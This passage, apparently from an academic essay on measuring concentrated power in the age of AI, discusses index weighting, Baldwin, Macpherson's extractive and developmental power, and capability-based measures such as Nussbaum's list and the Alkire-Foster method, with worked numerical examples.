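Suppose someone did fill in the index. Actor X scores 9 on bases and 3 on means, while actor Y scores 5 and 6. Who has more power depends on how one combines the scores:

| Method | X | Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 6 | 5.5 | X |
| Average with weights of 0.3 for bases and 0.7 for means | 4.8 | 5.7 | Y |
| Geometric mean with equal weights | 5.2 | 5.5 | Y |
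| Lower of the two scores | 3 | 5 | Y |

With a weighted average, X is ahead whenever bases get more than 3/7 (about 43 percent) of the weight. A panel that gave means slightly more weight than bases could therefore reverse the ranking, even if everyone agreed on the facts.

The geometric mean multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, so a low score does more damage than it does to an average. *The AI Transformation Gap Index*, a measure of how well companies use AI, avoids averages for this reason. According to *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a company with excellent automation and poor data should not get a middling score, because the automation cannot work without the data. It uses a general formula from economics, which for two scores a and b is:

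S = (w × aᵖ + (1 − w) × bᵖ)^(1/p)

Here w is the weight on a, and p sets how much a high score can make up for a low one. With p = 1, the formula is a weighted average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and as p becomes very negative, it approaches the lower score.

Bases and means do seem to need each other. If a company has no way to use its fortune on a university, the fortune gives it no power over the university, and the geometric mean is accordingly zero. However, the geometric mean makes sense only if zero on the scale means none. If the panel had used a scale that started at 5, so that every score was 5 points higher, the geometric means would be 10.6 for X and 10.5 for Y, putting X ahead. The ranking by ordinary average depends instead on the units. If the panel had scored means out of 20 rather than 10, X would have 9 and 6, Y would have 5 and 12, and Y would lead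 by 8.5 to 7.5. Experts' ratings of power have no natural zero or unit, so the choice of scale can change the ranking under either method.

It is also odd to add up the entries in the vector, because they play different roles. Bases and means help to produce power, and degree is the result. If a company's grant changed a department's research, the company would score for its money, for the grant and for the change. A respected scientist who brought about the same change with one letter would score far lower.

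Designers of an index can at least test how much the weights affect the results. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a report on laws against misinformation, scores countries by the powers their regulators have. Its main index gives 1 point each for requiring coverage and requiring corrections, 2 for removing content, 3 for fines and 5 for imprisonment. An alternative version gives every power 1 point. Both versions show the same regional pattern, with the highest averages in Asia-Pacific and Africa and the lowest in the group that includes Western Europe. Individual countries can still change places. A country whose regulators can only imprison people would score 5 on the main index, ahead of one whose regulators can require coverage, require corrections and remove content, which would score 4. On the alternative index, the second country would lead by 3 to 1. Such a test can support claims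 about broad groups while showing that a ranking of individual actors is unreliable, and a measure of concentrated power needs to score individual actors accurately.

### Baldwin's objection to a single number

The political scientist David Baldwin argued for decades that scholars should stop trying to measure a country's overall power. His main reason, set out in 1979, is that politics has no equivalent of money. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, and prices let anyone compare the two. A government that can deter a nuclear attack cannot exchange that ability for leadership of the developing world. In *Power Analysis and World Politics*, Baldwin called the idea of a single international power structure, unrelated to any particular issue, "virtually meaningless".

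The same resource can even help in one setting and harm in another. Baldwin's example is that a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with nuclear attack would be certain to lose. He thought that when a supposedly strong country fails to get its way, it has more likely been playing poker with a great bridge hand than, as people often say, playing good cards badly. An AI company's close ties to the military might help it win government contracts but make it harder to recruit researchers, so a high score for "connections" would not show whether the company could get what it wanted.

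Baldwin, in *Power and International Relations*, compares looking for the most powerful country to ranking a golfer, a swimmer, an archer, a runner and a weightlifter by athletic ability. One can measure how well each does in their own sport, but a combined ranking requires deciding how much each sport counts, which facts about the athletes can't determine. He recommends measuring how power is distributed within a specified scope and domain, for example over trade policy in one region. Composite indices can be useful when limited in this way. Baldwin thinks better of the Correlates of War project's index of national capabilities than of most others, because researchers developed it for military questions and have mostly used it for them.

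More recent practice still has this problem. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, notes that Nigeria's measured GDP rose by 89 percent overnight in 2014 when statisticians updated their methods. Many formulas for national power would have shown Nigeria's power almost doubling. Kitchen also warns that officials who are given a score on a dashboard may start to pursue the score itself.

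Kim and colleagues accept much of Baldwin's work, but reply that their index starts from a clear definition of power, measures relations rather than possessions, and covers more than resources. They acknowledge that the dimensions may not be comparable, and say that one can compare them one at a time or combine them. They also make a practical case for simplification. The Human Development Index got policymakers to look beyond income, and the HHI helps competition authorities judge mergers. An imperfect index of AI and power could still show the most important trends to people who would not read 156 separate assessments.

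This reply works well for the relations between pairs, where the index would do roughly what Baldwin recommends, as long as it keeps the parts of the scope separate. It is weaker for the profile of each actor's overall power. Comparing the dimensions one at a time avoids arbitrary weights, but often doesn't show which actor has more power. If the six entries were unrelated, one of two actors would be ahead on all six only about 3 percent of the time. Real entries are probably related, since rich actors tend to have more means, but many comparisons would still be undecided.

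The comparison with the HHI supports Baldwin. Competition authorities can calculate market shares because sales have a common unit, money. An index of power has no such unit, so its designers would have to decide how much weight to give each indicator. A panel of experts can choose the weights openly, but it cannot find the right ones in the data.

### Other ways to divide power

The six entries describe the parts of a power relation but do not distinguish between kinds of power. In *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), the sociologist Michael Mann names four sources: ideological, economic, military and political. People can convert some of each into another, as when a business owner funds a politician, but they can also have much of one and little of another. A senior police official, for example, may have a lot of political power and a modest salary.

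*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) uses a similar list of five "modalities". Economic power is the ability to give or withhold resources. Epistemic power is control over data and information, and narrative power is the ability to shape how people interpret it. Authoritative power depends on people accepting an actor's right to command, and physical power depends on force or control of movement. The list roughly divides Mann's ideological power into epistemic and narrative power, which is useful for analysing AI. A company whose model summarises the news for millions of people has epistemic power even if it never tries to persuade them of anything.

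These lists could complement the vector, because each kind of power has its own bases, means and scope. They would also expose a gap in it. Kim and colleagues discuss governments' use of laws, purchasing and standards, but do not mention police or armies. A list with a military or physical category would have drawn attention to this omission, which matters because many of the worst scenarios involve a small group using AI to seize a state. The lists do not solve the aggregation problem, though. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe that epistemic power feeds into the other kinds, for instance when better data leads to better investments or more accurate weapons. Adding the five together would therefore count some power twice.

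*The Digital Gorilla* also differs from the index on who can hold power. It counts an AI system as an actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises, if others have to plan around the system's operations, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily override it. Kim and colleagues count only the people and organisations that shape AI systems.

Counting AI systems as separate actors can change a measure of concentration considerably. Suppose a company has 60 percent of the power in some area, the state 30 percent and the public 10 percent, which gives an HHI of 4,600. The company then hands half of its decisions to an AI system that it fully controls. If the system counts as a separate actor, the HHI falls to 2,800, although the company is as powerful as before. If nobody can in practice overrule the system, leaving it out produces the opposite error, because the measure still attributes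 to the company control that it has lost.

A case in *The Digital Gorilla* shows how hard it can be to tell which situation applies. An automated system at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud. Staff relied on it, and claimants had no meaningful way to contest the result, so from their position the system met the test for an actor. But the department paused parts of the system after public criticism, which suggests it could have overruled the system all along.

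### What an index of power over leaves out

Kim and colleagues deliberately limit the index to power over others, so it would not measure an actor's power to do things without anyone else's cooperation. They also say the aim is not to eliminate the disparity, since governments should have more power than companies to make regulations. The index would therefore show that a power relation had changed, and its users would have to judge whether the change was bad.

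The omission matters most when powerful actors stop needing other people. Suppose a company employs most of the workers in a town and decides when they work, what they do and how they dress. It then automates its factory and dismisses them. The company no longer gives them orders, so its measured power over them may fall sharply. The workers' power over the company also falls, because they can no longer strike, and the measured disparity might shrink. Yet the company can now produce everything it did before without them, while they have lost their income and perhaps the chance to use their skills. An index of power over others would not measure either change.

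## Extractive and developmental power

The dismissed workers in that town have lost a great deal, although nobody has gained power over them. The Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson drew a distinction that helps describe their loss. He distinguished *extractive power*, the ability to benefit from other people's capacities, from *developmental power*, the ability to use and develop one's own. Macpherson thought that Western democracies justified themselves by promising everyone developmental power, while their economies let some people gain extractive power in ways that left the rest worse off.

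### Two ways to count a person's powers

In *Maksimalizacija demokracije* (the Croatian translation of "The Maximization of Democracy", the opening essay of his 1973 book *Democratic Theory*), Macpherson contrasts two views of human beings. On one view, people are consumers with unlimited desires, and a good society satisfies as many of those desires as it can. On the other, people are doers, who find satisfaction in using their capacities and not only in what they get as a result. *The Political Thought of C.B. Macpherson* (Cunningham 2019) notes that the ideal of the doer goes back to Aristotle, and that John Stuart Mill, T. H. Green and John Dewey helped make it democratic by extending it to everyone.

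Each view implies a different way of counting powers. If people are consumers, a person's powers are their present means of getting what they want, which is Hobbes's definition. These means include the person's own energy and skill, plus any command over the energy and skill of others, minus whatever the person has lost to others. Macpherson calls this concept descriptive because it covers the powers people actually have, however they got them.

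If people are doers, their powers are their potential to use and develop human capacities. Macpherson calls this concept ethical because it rests on a judgement about what a human life is for. It covers the opportunity to use a capacity as well as the capacity itself, so lacking a piano reduces a trained pianist's powers even though the skill remains. On the descriptive concept, the pianist simply has fewer means than someone who owns a piano.

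Developmental power is Macpherson's later name for power in the ethical sense. The descriptive concept adds extractive power, a person's ability "to command the services of others" (quoted from the book in MacIntyre's *On Democratic Theory*, 1976). Parker, Vaux and colleagues (1974), in *Reviews*, link extractive power to the view of people as consumers, because other people's services are one more means of getting what one wants.

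Macpherson was reluctant to specify the human capacities, but he did offer a list. It includes rational understanding, moral judgement and action, creating or contemplating art, friendship, love and sometimes religious experience. He later added productive work, curiosity, laughter and games. (Later theorists drew up fuller lists, with measurement in mind.)

### The net transfer of powers

People who own no land, tools or capital need access to someone else's before they can use their skills. The owner can demand something in return for that access, and they give up part of their own powers to get it. Macpherson calls the result a net transfer of powers from people who do not own the means of labour to people who do.

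Suppose a joiner has no workshop and takes a job in someone else's. The joiner's work adds $300 a day to the value of the timber, and the wage is $200. Of the remaining $100, $40 replaces worn-out saws. Macpherson does not count this $40 as part of the transfer, because every society has to set aside some of its work to maintain its equipment. The other $60 goes to the owner's own benefit and is part of the transfer.

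Leiss (1988), in *C. B. Macpherson*, identifies two losses in Macpherson's account beyond the joiner's $60. The joiner no longer decides what to make or how to make it. Macpherson also expected someone whose work is out of his own control to be "somewhat mindless in the rest of his activities", though Leiss complains that he never gave an example of a mindless activity. The owner gains the $60 and perhaps some control, but nobody gains what the joiner loses outside work. Calling this a "transfer" therefore understates the damage, if Macpherson is right about the effects of such work.

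An example shows why he thought a Hobbesian measure could not register any of this as a loss. Suppose two people could each exercise 10 units of their capacities if both had free access to a workshop. One of them owns it and takes 4 units from the other in return for access. A Hobbesian measure counts only the means each person has after this transfer, which are 14 units for the owner and 6 for the worker. The total is still 20, so no loss appears. If the worker has never had free access to a workshop, the figures also don't show that the worker could have exercised 10.

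A measure of developmental power starts from the 10 units that each person could exercise. The owner still has 10, because the work of others adds to the owner's means but not to the owner's capacities. The worker has 6, so the total has fallen from 20 to 16.

The Hobbesian figures show inequality, with the owner holding 70 percent of the power and the worker 30 percent. This gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 5,800, compared with 5,000 for two equal holders. These figures are enough for someone who wants to know only how concentrated power is. Macpherson objects to the further claim that such an economy gives each person as much power as possible. On the descriptive concept that claim can look true, because the workshop's owner has gained power and the worker's power is defined as whatever power he or she has.

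Macpherson also wanted to explain how the transfer arises among free people. Armed force explains it in slave and feudal societies. In a market society, he argues, it begins with a right to accumulate unlimited property, which people accept as an incentive to produce. Because people differ in ability, most of the capital and land ends up with one group, and everyone else has to pay that group for access. He thought people would accept such a right only if they believed it is rational to want more without end, a belief he dated to the seventeenth century.

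The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use "extractive" differently. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), *extractive institutions* are rules that let a narrow elite take income and wealth from the rest of society, such as the system of forced labour that Spain imposed in the silver mines of Potosí. Inclusive institutions, by contrast, offer secure property, impartial courts and a free choice of occupation. Macpherson would agree that Potosí was extractive, but he would also find a net transfer under inclusive institutions, even in the case of a joiner who freely chooses among several workshops in a country with honest courts. Acemoglu and Robinson classify the institutions of whole countries, mainly to explain why some are poor, while Macpherson describes a relation between people who own the means of labour and people who don't.

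### Measuring power by what stands in its way

It is hard to observe how far someone could develop his or her capacities. In "Problems of a Non-Market Theory of Democracy", another essay in the same book, Macpherson proposes to measure developmental power through the impediments to it. He names three:

- a lack of adequate means of life, such as food and shelter;
- a lack of access to the means of labour, such as land, tools and capital;
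- a lack of protection against invasion by others, such as assault or arbitrary arrest.

Each of these impediments reduces a person's developmental power, which is greatest when the person faces none of them. An observer can check whether people have enough to eat, whether they have access to the equipment they need and whether the police protect them, without knowing what they would do with their lives if nothing impeded them.

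Macpherson thought another advantage of claims about powers is that they don't require adding together different people's satisfactions. Economists had given up doing this because no common scale exists for comparing one person's pleasure in a meal with another's. For that reason, he argues, nobody can show that markets produce the greatest total satisfaction. A claim about powers concerns only whether everyone has the fullest opportunity to use whatever capacities they have, regardless of how much they enjoy it.

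This works for a society with no impediments, but the problem returns when we compare real societies. Suppose that in one country everyone has access to the means of labour but the government jails its critics, while in another, speech is free but a third of the population can get access to capital only through an employer. To say which country allows more developmental power, we have to decide how much each impediment matters. Macpherson himself judges that the absence or severe restriction of civil and political liberties reduces people's powers more than the market's net transfer does. He may well be right, but this judgement is a weighting, as open to dispute as the weights in a composite index.

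It is also unclear what should count as an impediment. Levine (1976), in *The Political Theory of Social Democracy*, a critical notice of the book, gives the example of running a mile. If someone can't run one in three minutes, probably nobody is responsible, but if they can't run one in six, other people and social arrangements are often partly responsible, perhaps because the person has a desk job, a poor diet or no time to train. Levine doubts that anyone can say where simple inability ends and an impediment begins.

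In the workshop example, the answer changes the measurement. The worker exercises 6 units out of a possible 10, so the impediments remove 4. If 2 of the missing units are due to a lack of talent, the possible total is 8 and the impediments remove only 2. Macpherson's approach can still work despite some of this vagueness when the aim is to compare groups or periods. If a town's employer closes and half the residents can no longer practise their trade, a lack of talent does not explain the loss, because their talent did not change when the employer left. The vagueness is more serious for a claim about how much power any one person has lost.

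### Capacities that might conflict

Macpherson assumed that people can use and develop their essential capacities without preventing others from doing the same. If so, developmental power can increase for everyone at once. If not, a society that removes an impediment to one person's development may create one for someone else.

Macpherson acknowledged that this large assumption "may be too good to be true", but wrote that any fully democratic theory needs it. Dunn (1974), in *Democracy Unretrieved, or the Political Theory of Professor Macpherson*, replies that deliberately inflicting intense pain on others, which Macpherson plainly did not want to maximize, is also a human capacity. It can take intelligence, physical skill and work, as in torture or boxing, and even societies that despise markets have paid people to do it.

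Leiss reports that Macpherson responded by counting as human capacities only those whose use and development do not prevent other people from using and developing theirs. This excludes torture, but it makes the assumption true by definition. The restriction also makes the measure depend on a moral judgement about which abilities count. Macpherson would not have minded this, since he called the concept ethical from the start.

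The restriction does not deal with competition for the same resources. Two astronomers may want the same telescope on the same night, and one will have to wait even though neither's understanding of the stars gets in the way of the other's. Macpherson allowed for this by limiting each person's access so that resources of equal value remain for everyone else. Cunningham adds that, on Macpherson's view, people need each other's cooperation to develop at all, as the astronomers need the engineers who built the telescope. These replies are persuasive for things that people can share or take turns with, but weaker for scarce things such as the post of chief conductor or a seat in the cabinet. Political influence is partly of that kind, because giving one person's vote more weight in a decision gives someone else's less.

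### When machines replace the worker

Macpherson's distinction has a consequence for AI that he did not draw. Suppose the workshop's owner buys AI systems and robots that do everything the worker did. The owner has no more use for the worker and no reason to let the worker in. The worker has no other workshop to go to and no other income. Suppose also that the machines supply the same 4 units the owner used to take from the worker:

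| | Owner's present means | Worker's present means | Extraction | Owner's developmental power | Worker's developmental power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have free access | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The worker pays for access | 14 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Machines replace the worker | 14 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, extraction falls to zero, and so does what the worker can do. The second zero is an extreme, since a real person in this position could still think, joke and love, at least until the savings ran out. A measure of extraction alone would give this row the same score as the first, where both people work freely, even though one of them now has nothing to work with. Such a measure tracks how much some people live off others, and exclusion ends that relationship. The economist Joan Robinson made a similar point in 1962, writing that the misery of being exploited by capitalists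 is nothing compared to the misery of not being exploited at all.

Extraction arguably continues when developers train AI models on what people have written, drawn and recorded, because the owner's machines may then be using the worker's past skill without the worker's further help. This stretches Macpherson's account, in which people hand over their powers in exchange for access to the means of labour. Even if the account is extended this way, the worker in the last row is no better off, since the worker gets no access in return.

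The Hobbesian measure does better than a measure of extraction in this case. The worker's present means fall from 6 to 0, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises from 5,800 to 10,000. But the Hobbesian measure can mislead after redistribution. Suppose the government taxes the owner and gives the worker goods worth 8 units. The worker's present means are now greater than in the old job. On Macpherson's account, the payment removes one impediment, the lack of means of life, but leaves another, the lack of access to the means of labour. The value of the goods does not show whether the worker has gained overall, with more time for friends, study or music, or has lost because the trade was the main outlet for his or her abilities.

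Macpherson hoped that automation and new sources of energy might end the need for constant compulsory labour, so that people could spend their time developing their capacities. He admitted that experts disagreed about whether this would happen, and whether it could happen within a market economy. The last row of the table involves the same machines, but differs from his hope in who has access to them and to what they produce.

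In later work he proposed a way to secure that access. Leiss describes how Macpherson broadened the idea of property from a right to exclude others from one's possessions to include a right not to be excluded oneself. Everyone would have a claim to enough income for a decent life and to a share in the political power that controls how society uses its capital. The dismissed worker would then have a say in what the machines do as well as a payment. An observer applying this to AI could check whether the people an AI system displaces have any vote over how its owners use it, as well as how much compensation they receive.

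Macpherson's two categories also leave out part of the owner's power. The 4 units from the machines are not extractive power, because they no longer come from other people, and they are not developmental power, because the owner is not using their own capacities. They are power in the wider sense of being able to do things. If the owner bought a thousand such machines, this power would grow to 4,000 units, while extractive power stayed at zero and developmental power stayed at 10. Macpherson's measures would show what the worker had lost but not how much the owner's power had grown.

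### Free access as a baseline

Whether employment reduces workers' power depends on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose a worker could exercise 2 units of developmental power at home with hand tools, 6 as an employee in a workshop and 10 with free access to the workshop. The job then gives the worker 4 more units than working at home, but 4 fewer than free access would. Defenders of capitalism usually make the first comparison and Macpherson makes the second, so they can agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the worker has lost anything.

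Macpherson's comparison needs some reason to think free access is possible. He considered two arrangements that might allow it. In a society of independent producers, everyone owns the tools they use. He ruled this out for modern economies because such a society could use only equipment that one person can operate, which would not support the standard of living people expect. Under socialism, no class of owners would charge for access, but he conceded that socialism might reduce people's powers in other ways. Existing socialist states had not established civil and political liberties, and he did not know whether this was due to socialism or to the circumstances in which those states arose. He concluded that experience could neither confirm nor refute the claim that liberal democracy maximizes people's powers compared with every possible alternative.

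This concession is significant because it means a measure built on impediments needs an estimate of what a reformed society could achieve, which is much harder to get than data on the existing one. If the best feasible arrangement would give the worker 8 units and not 10, the worker loses 2 units through employment. If no feasible arrangement would give more than 6, the worker loses none.

Levine notes that in a society of independent producers, where people sell what they make but never their labour, a market could give everyone equal freedom from material impediments, perhaps more easily than any other system. But he considers such a society unstable, because some producers would do better than others, buy them out and eventually employ them. He thinks the state could prevent this only by interfering constantly and illiberally in people's affairs. AI could weaken Macpherson's own reason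 for dismissing such a society, because one person with capable AI agents might do work that used to take a whole company. But that person would probably rent the computing power from one of a few large firms, and so would again be paying for access.

Another objection is that modern states already give back what owners take. Taxes on owners pay for schools, health care and benefits, so the two transfers might cancel out. Macpherson replies that a welfare state still relies on profit to get most of its work done. If it taxed away all of the owners' gain, they would have no reason to invest, and production would fall. This shows that the transfer cannot reach zero in such an economy, but not that it must stay large. If the owner would keep the workshop open for 1 unit, the state could return the other 3. Macpherson's argument is stronger for losses that money does not cover, since a tax credit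 does not let the joiner decide what to make.

Leiss, who is broadly sympathetic, thinks Macpherson drew the contrast between doing and consuming too sharply. Shopping, cooking, dressing and furnishing a home can all express a person's individuality, and Macpherson seems never to have considered that these activities might be worthwhile. Leiss adds that most Canadians in 1988 believed they were already using their capacities to a significant extent, and did not see markets as an obstacle. Macpherson's partial answer was to accept that consuming and self-development are compatible in principle, and to direct his criticism at a system that gives some people an unlimited right to accumulate. On that version of the view, a measure would have reason to mark down an economy that leaves other people without access to the means of labour, but not a person who loves clothes.

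### Impediments inside a person

All three of Macpherson's impediments are external. The political theorists Steven Lukes and Virginia Held objected that people can also lack power because of what they have learned to believe about themselves. A woman who grows up hearing that engineering is for men may never apply to study it, even if no law stops her and she can afford the fees. Lukes and Held traced the omission to Macpherson's picture of human beings, which they considered too individualistic. Someone who assumes that each person has a fixed set of capacities to be released can easily overlook how far a society forms those capacities and people's ideas about them.

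Ballingall's *A Defence of Human Nature in Aristotelian Practical Science* defends Macpherson by comparing him with Aristotle. Aristotle also believed in a human nature and described a good life as the development of an individual's abilities, yet few writers have understood better how communities shape their members. A theory of individual development therefore need not ignore social influence. Ballingall also points out that Macpherson thought human nature was partly historical, so new capacities become possible, and visible, as societies change. This answers the charge that Macpherson's theory could not recognise internal impediments, but it does not provide a way to measure them.

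A better starting point is Macpherson's own idea of liberty, which Caterino and Hansen (2019), in *Critical Theory, Democracy, and the Challenge of Neoliberalism*, read as freedom from unnecessary internal and external impediments, with capitalist private property as their main source. His claim about the joiner's evenings fits that reading because it describes how work under someone else's control, an external impediment, produces an internal one. Researchers could test the claim by following people who move into more or less closely supervised jobs and recording what they do outside work. Asking people whether anything prevents them from doing what they want would be less useful, since someone who has given up wanting to be an engineer would answer no.

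## Measures built on a list of human capacities or needs

The economist Amartya Sen had a similar doubt about asking people whether they are satisfied. People who live in deprivation often lower their expectations to cope, so they may say they are content with very little. Sen proposed looking instead at what people can actually do and become, which Macpherson approached indirectly through impediments. Anyone who measures this has to decide which human capacities matter and how much of each is enough, after which the work is mostly arithmetic.

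### Sen's capability approach

Sen calls human capacities "capabilities", by which he means real opportunities rather than formal permissions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) illustrates the difference with voting. A woman with the legal right to vote lacks the capacity if the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. Someone who lives next door to the polling station has the capacity even if they stay at home.

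Sen uses "functionings" to mean the things a person actually does or is, such as voting or being well nourished. A person who fasts and a person who starves have the same functioning, since neither eats, but only the person fasting could have eaten.

In a 1979 lecture, "Equality of What?", Sen contrasted this approach with two common alternatives. One is to compare people's resources. Two people may have the same income, but if one uses a wheelchair, that person has to spend some of it on the chair and still cannot enter a building that has only steps. The other is to compare satisfaction. If the wheelchair user is cheerful by nature and the other person is hard to please, a government that wanted to equalise satisfaction would take money from the wheelchair user.

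Chips, money and shares are all resources, so Sen's objection applies to indicators that count them. The objection does not settle what to count instead. A measure of opportunities needs some way of selecting which ones to count, since opportunities include choosing between two brands of washing liquid and being able to pollute a river.

### Who chooses the list

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum makes the selection herself. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, lists ten capacities that she considers necessary for a life with human dignity:

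| Capacity | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Life | living to a normal age |
| Bodily health | food, shelter, reproductive health |
| Bodily integrity | free movement, safety from assault |
| Senses, imagination and thought | education, free expression |
| Emotions | love, grief, attachment to others |
| Practical reason | forming and questioning a plan for one's life |
| Affiliation | living with others, being treated as an equal |
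| Other species | living in relation to animals and nature |
| Play | laughter and recreation |
| Control over one's environment | effective political participation, property, decent work |

On Nussbaum's view, each capacity has a threshold, and a society that leaves any citizen below any threshold falls short of full justice, however rich it is. Courts and legislatures fill in the details, so Germany and the United States may draw the limits of free speech differently. A state must give people the opportunity to exercise each capacity but need not make them exercise it, so the American Amish, who believe it is wrong to take part in politics, can still support everyone's right to vote.

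Sen has declined to endorse any such list. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he argues that the relevant capacities depend on the purpose, since a study of poverty and an assessment of human rights may need different ones. He wants people to select and weigh them through public discussion each time. A "fixed and final" list would also not reflect what people later learn about which capacities matter.

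Nussbaum thinks this leaves Sen without a usable goal, because freedoms conflict. Rich people's freedom to make large campaign donations makes everyone else's vote worth less, and factories' freedom to pollute takes away their neighbours' freedom to breathe clean air. Asking what people would pay for each freedom doesn't show which ones matter more. Many motorcyclists would pay a good deal to ride without a helmet, and many citizens would pay little for the right to vote, yet Nussbaum regards the vote as a basic entitlement and riding without a helmet as trivial.

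In a public discussion in 2001, Sen replied that freedom, like physical strength, is always good in itself, although people can use it badly. Nussbaum answered that some freedoms are unjust by definition, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race.

The example of the donors is useful for measuring concentrated power, because a measure that counted their freedom as a gain could record an increase in freedom while most people lost influence. But Nussbaum's argument shows only that each measure needs a selection, which Sen accepts, and not that one selection suits every purpose. Other researchers try to avoid the dispute by counting attainable goals without ranking them. Whoever writes a list, there is also a practical reason to keep it stable for some time. If researchers change it every few years, they cannot tell whether different results come from AI's effects on people's lives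 or from the new list.

*Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality* (2003), by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, proposes a procedure for choosing a list. Under this procedure, researchers should state their list openly, explain how they arrived at it, fit its level of detail to its use, and leave out nothing important. They should also write an ideal list before cutting it down to what the data allow. That step would be particularly useful for AI, where much of the relevant evidence is secret, because readers could see which capacities were left out only for lack of data. Robeyns's own list, for comparing men and women in Western countries, has 14 entries, including unpaid care work and control over one's time, which are not separate entries on Nussbaum's list.

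Course notes from Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* object that in practice Robeyns does much the same as Nussbaum. Both propose a list to educated audiences, collect comments and revise it. This seems fair, since Robeyns's list still depends on people's judgement, but her procedure makes that judgement easier to find and challenge.

Len Doyal and Ian Gough start from needs instead. *A Theory of Human Need* (1991) defines a need as something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not they want it. A diabetic needs insulin even if they want sugar. Doyal and Gough define serious harm as being unable to take part in one's society. They argue that people need physical health and autonomy to pursue any goal, where autonomy is the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. They then derive eleven more specific needs that contribute to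 health and autonomy in every society, including clean water, housing, education, physical security and economic security. People can meet the same need in different ways, for example by eating rice or bread.

Doyal and Gough's argument requires less agreement about the good life than Nussbaum's does. A monk and a stockbroker both need to be healthy enough to pursue their plans, even if only one of them cares about play. Autonomy is more contentious than health, because some people think a good life consists largely of obedience. Doyal and Gough can reply that even choosing whom to obey takes some autonomy, but they still have to say how much health and autonomy is enough.

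### From a list to a number

The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster devised a way to turn such a list into an index. Their method, set out in *Counting and multidimensional poverty measurement* (2011), uses a cutoff within each dimension and another across dimensions. The United Nations Development Programme uses the method in its global poverty index.

This example has four people and four equally weighted capacities: health, education, work and political participation. A 1 means the person falls below the cutoff for that capacity.

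| | Health | Education | Work | Politics | Deprivations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Carla | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| David | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Choose the dimensions and their weights, here four with a quarter each.
2. Set a cutoff for each dimension, such as six years of schooling for education.
3. Count each person's deprivations, as in the last column.
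4. Set a second cutoff, the number of deprivations at which a person counts as poor. With a threshold of two, Carla and David are poor.
5. Replace the entries of everyone else with zeros, so that Ben's lack of work drops out.
6. Find the headcount ratio, H, which is the proportion of people who are poor. It is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5.
7. Find the average intensity, A, which is the share of possible deprivations that poor people have. Carla has half of them and David all of them, so A is 0.75.
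8. Multiply the two to get the adjusted headcount ratio, M₀.

M₀ = H × A = 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375

The same number comes from counting the table directly, since 6 of its 16 entries are deprivations of poor people.

The adjustment matters because a plain headcount does not change when a poor person's life gets worse. If Carla fell ill, the headcount would stay at 0.5, but M₀ would rise to 7/16, or about 0.44. If David recovered his health and went back to school, the headcount would still be 0.5, while M₀ would fall to 0.25. A government judged only on the headcount would therefore do best to lift Carla out of poverty and ignore David.

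Researchers can also break the index down by dimension or by group. Two of the six deprivations concern work, so work accounts for a third of the total. Researchers could make the same calculation separately for people in occupations that AI has automated and for everyone else, to see whether the two groups were diverging and in which capacities.

The method also avoids a problem with composite indices, whose rankings can reverse when a scale changes. Alkire and Foster note that M₀ suits ordinal data, meaning scores that have an order but no meaningful unit. Whether a survey rates health from 1 to 5 or from 10 to 50, the same people fall below an equivalent cutoff. But M₀ ignores how far below the cutoff they are. If the schooling cutoff is above five years, someone with no schooling and someone with five years of it both get a 1. Alkire and Foster have related measures that include depth,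 but these need data with real units.

They also interpret M₀ as a measure of "unfreedom", the extent to which people lack capacities. This interpretation only works if the table records what people could do, but surveys more often record what people did. For example, a person who doesn't vote may be unable to vote or merely uninterested.

The results depend on the choices made in steps 1, 2 and 4, and *The Alkire-Foster Counting Methodology*, a textbook chapter, acknowledges that designing a particular measure involves value judgements. The table below changes only the second cutoff:

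| Deprivations needed to count as poor | H | A | M₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

That cutoff could decide whether the index detects concentrated power at all. If AI made everyone healthy and well educated and gave them work they enjoyed, while a small council made every political decision, nearly everyone would have exactly one deprivation. With a cutoff of two, nobody would be counted as poor and M₀ would be zero, while with a cutoff of one, nearly everyone would be counted as poor and M₀ would be about 0.25. Nussbaum's theory points to a cutoff of one, because she holds that a society cannot make up for neglecting one central capacity by promoting the others.

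### Benefit and harm from a single AI system

An index of this kind describes a population and doesn't identify what caused the deprivations. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, apply the ideas of Sen and Nussbaum to a narrower question, whether a particular AI system helps or harms a particular person. In their model, the ways a person can live depend on resources (x), personal characteristics such as eyesight or literacy (c), social conditions (s), and the use the person makes of the resources (f):

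b = f(x; s, c)

Here b is a list of functionings, in effect one possible life. All the lives open to a person make up that person's freedom. The lives that also reach a minimum level in each of Nussbaum's ten capacities make up the person's *real freedom*. An interaction with an AI system has to meet two conditions to be morally permissible:

- A person who had at least one life above all the minimums must still have one afterwards.
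- For each of the best lives that were open to the person, judged by the person's own considered values, there must still be one at least as good in every respect the person cares about.

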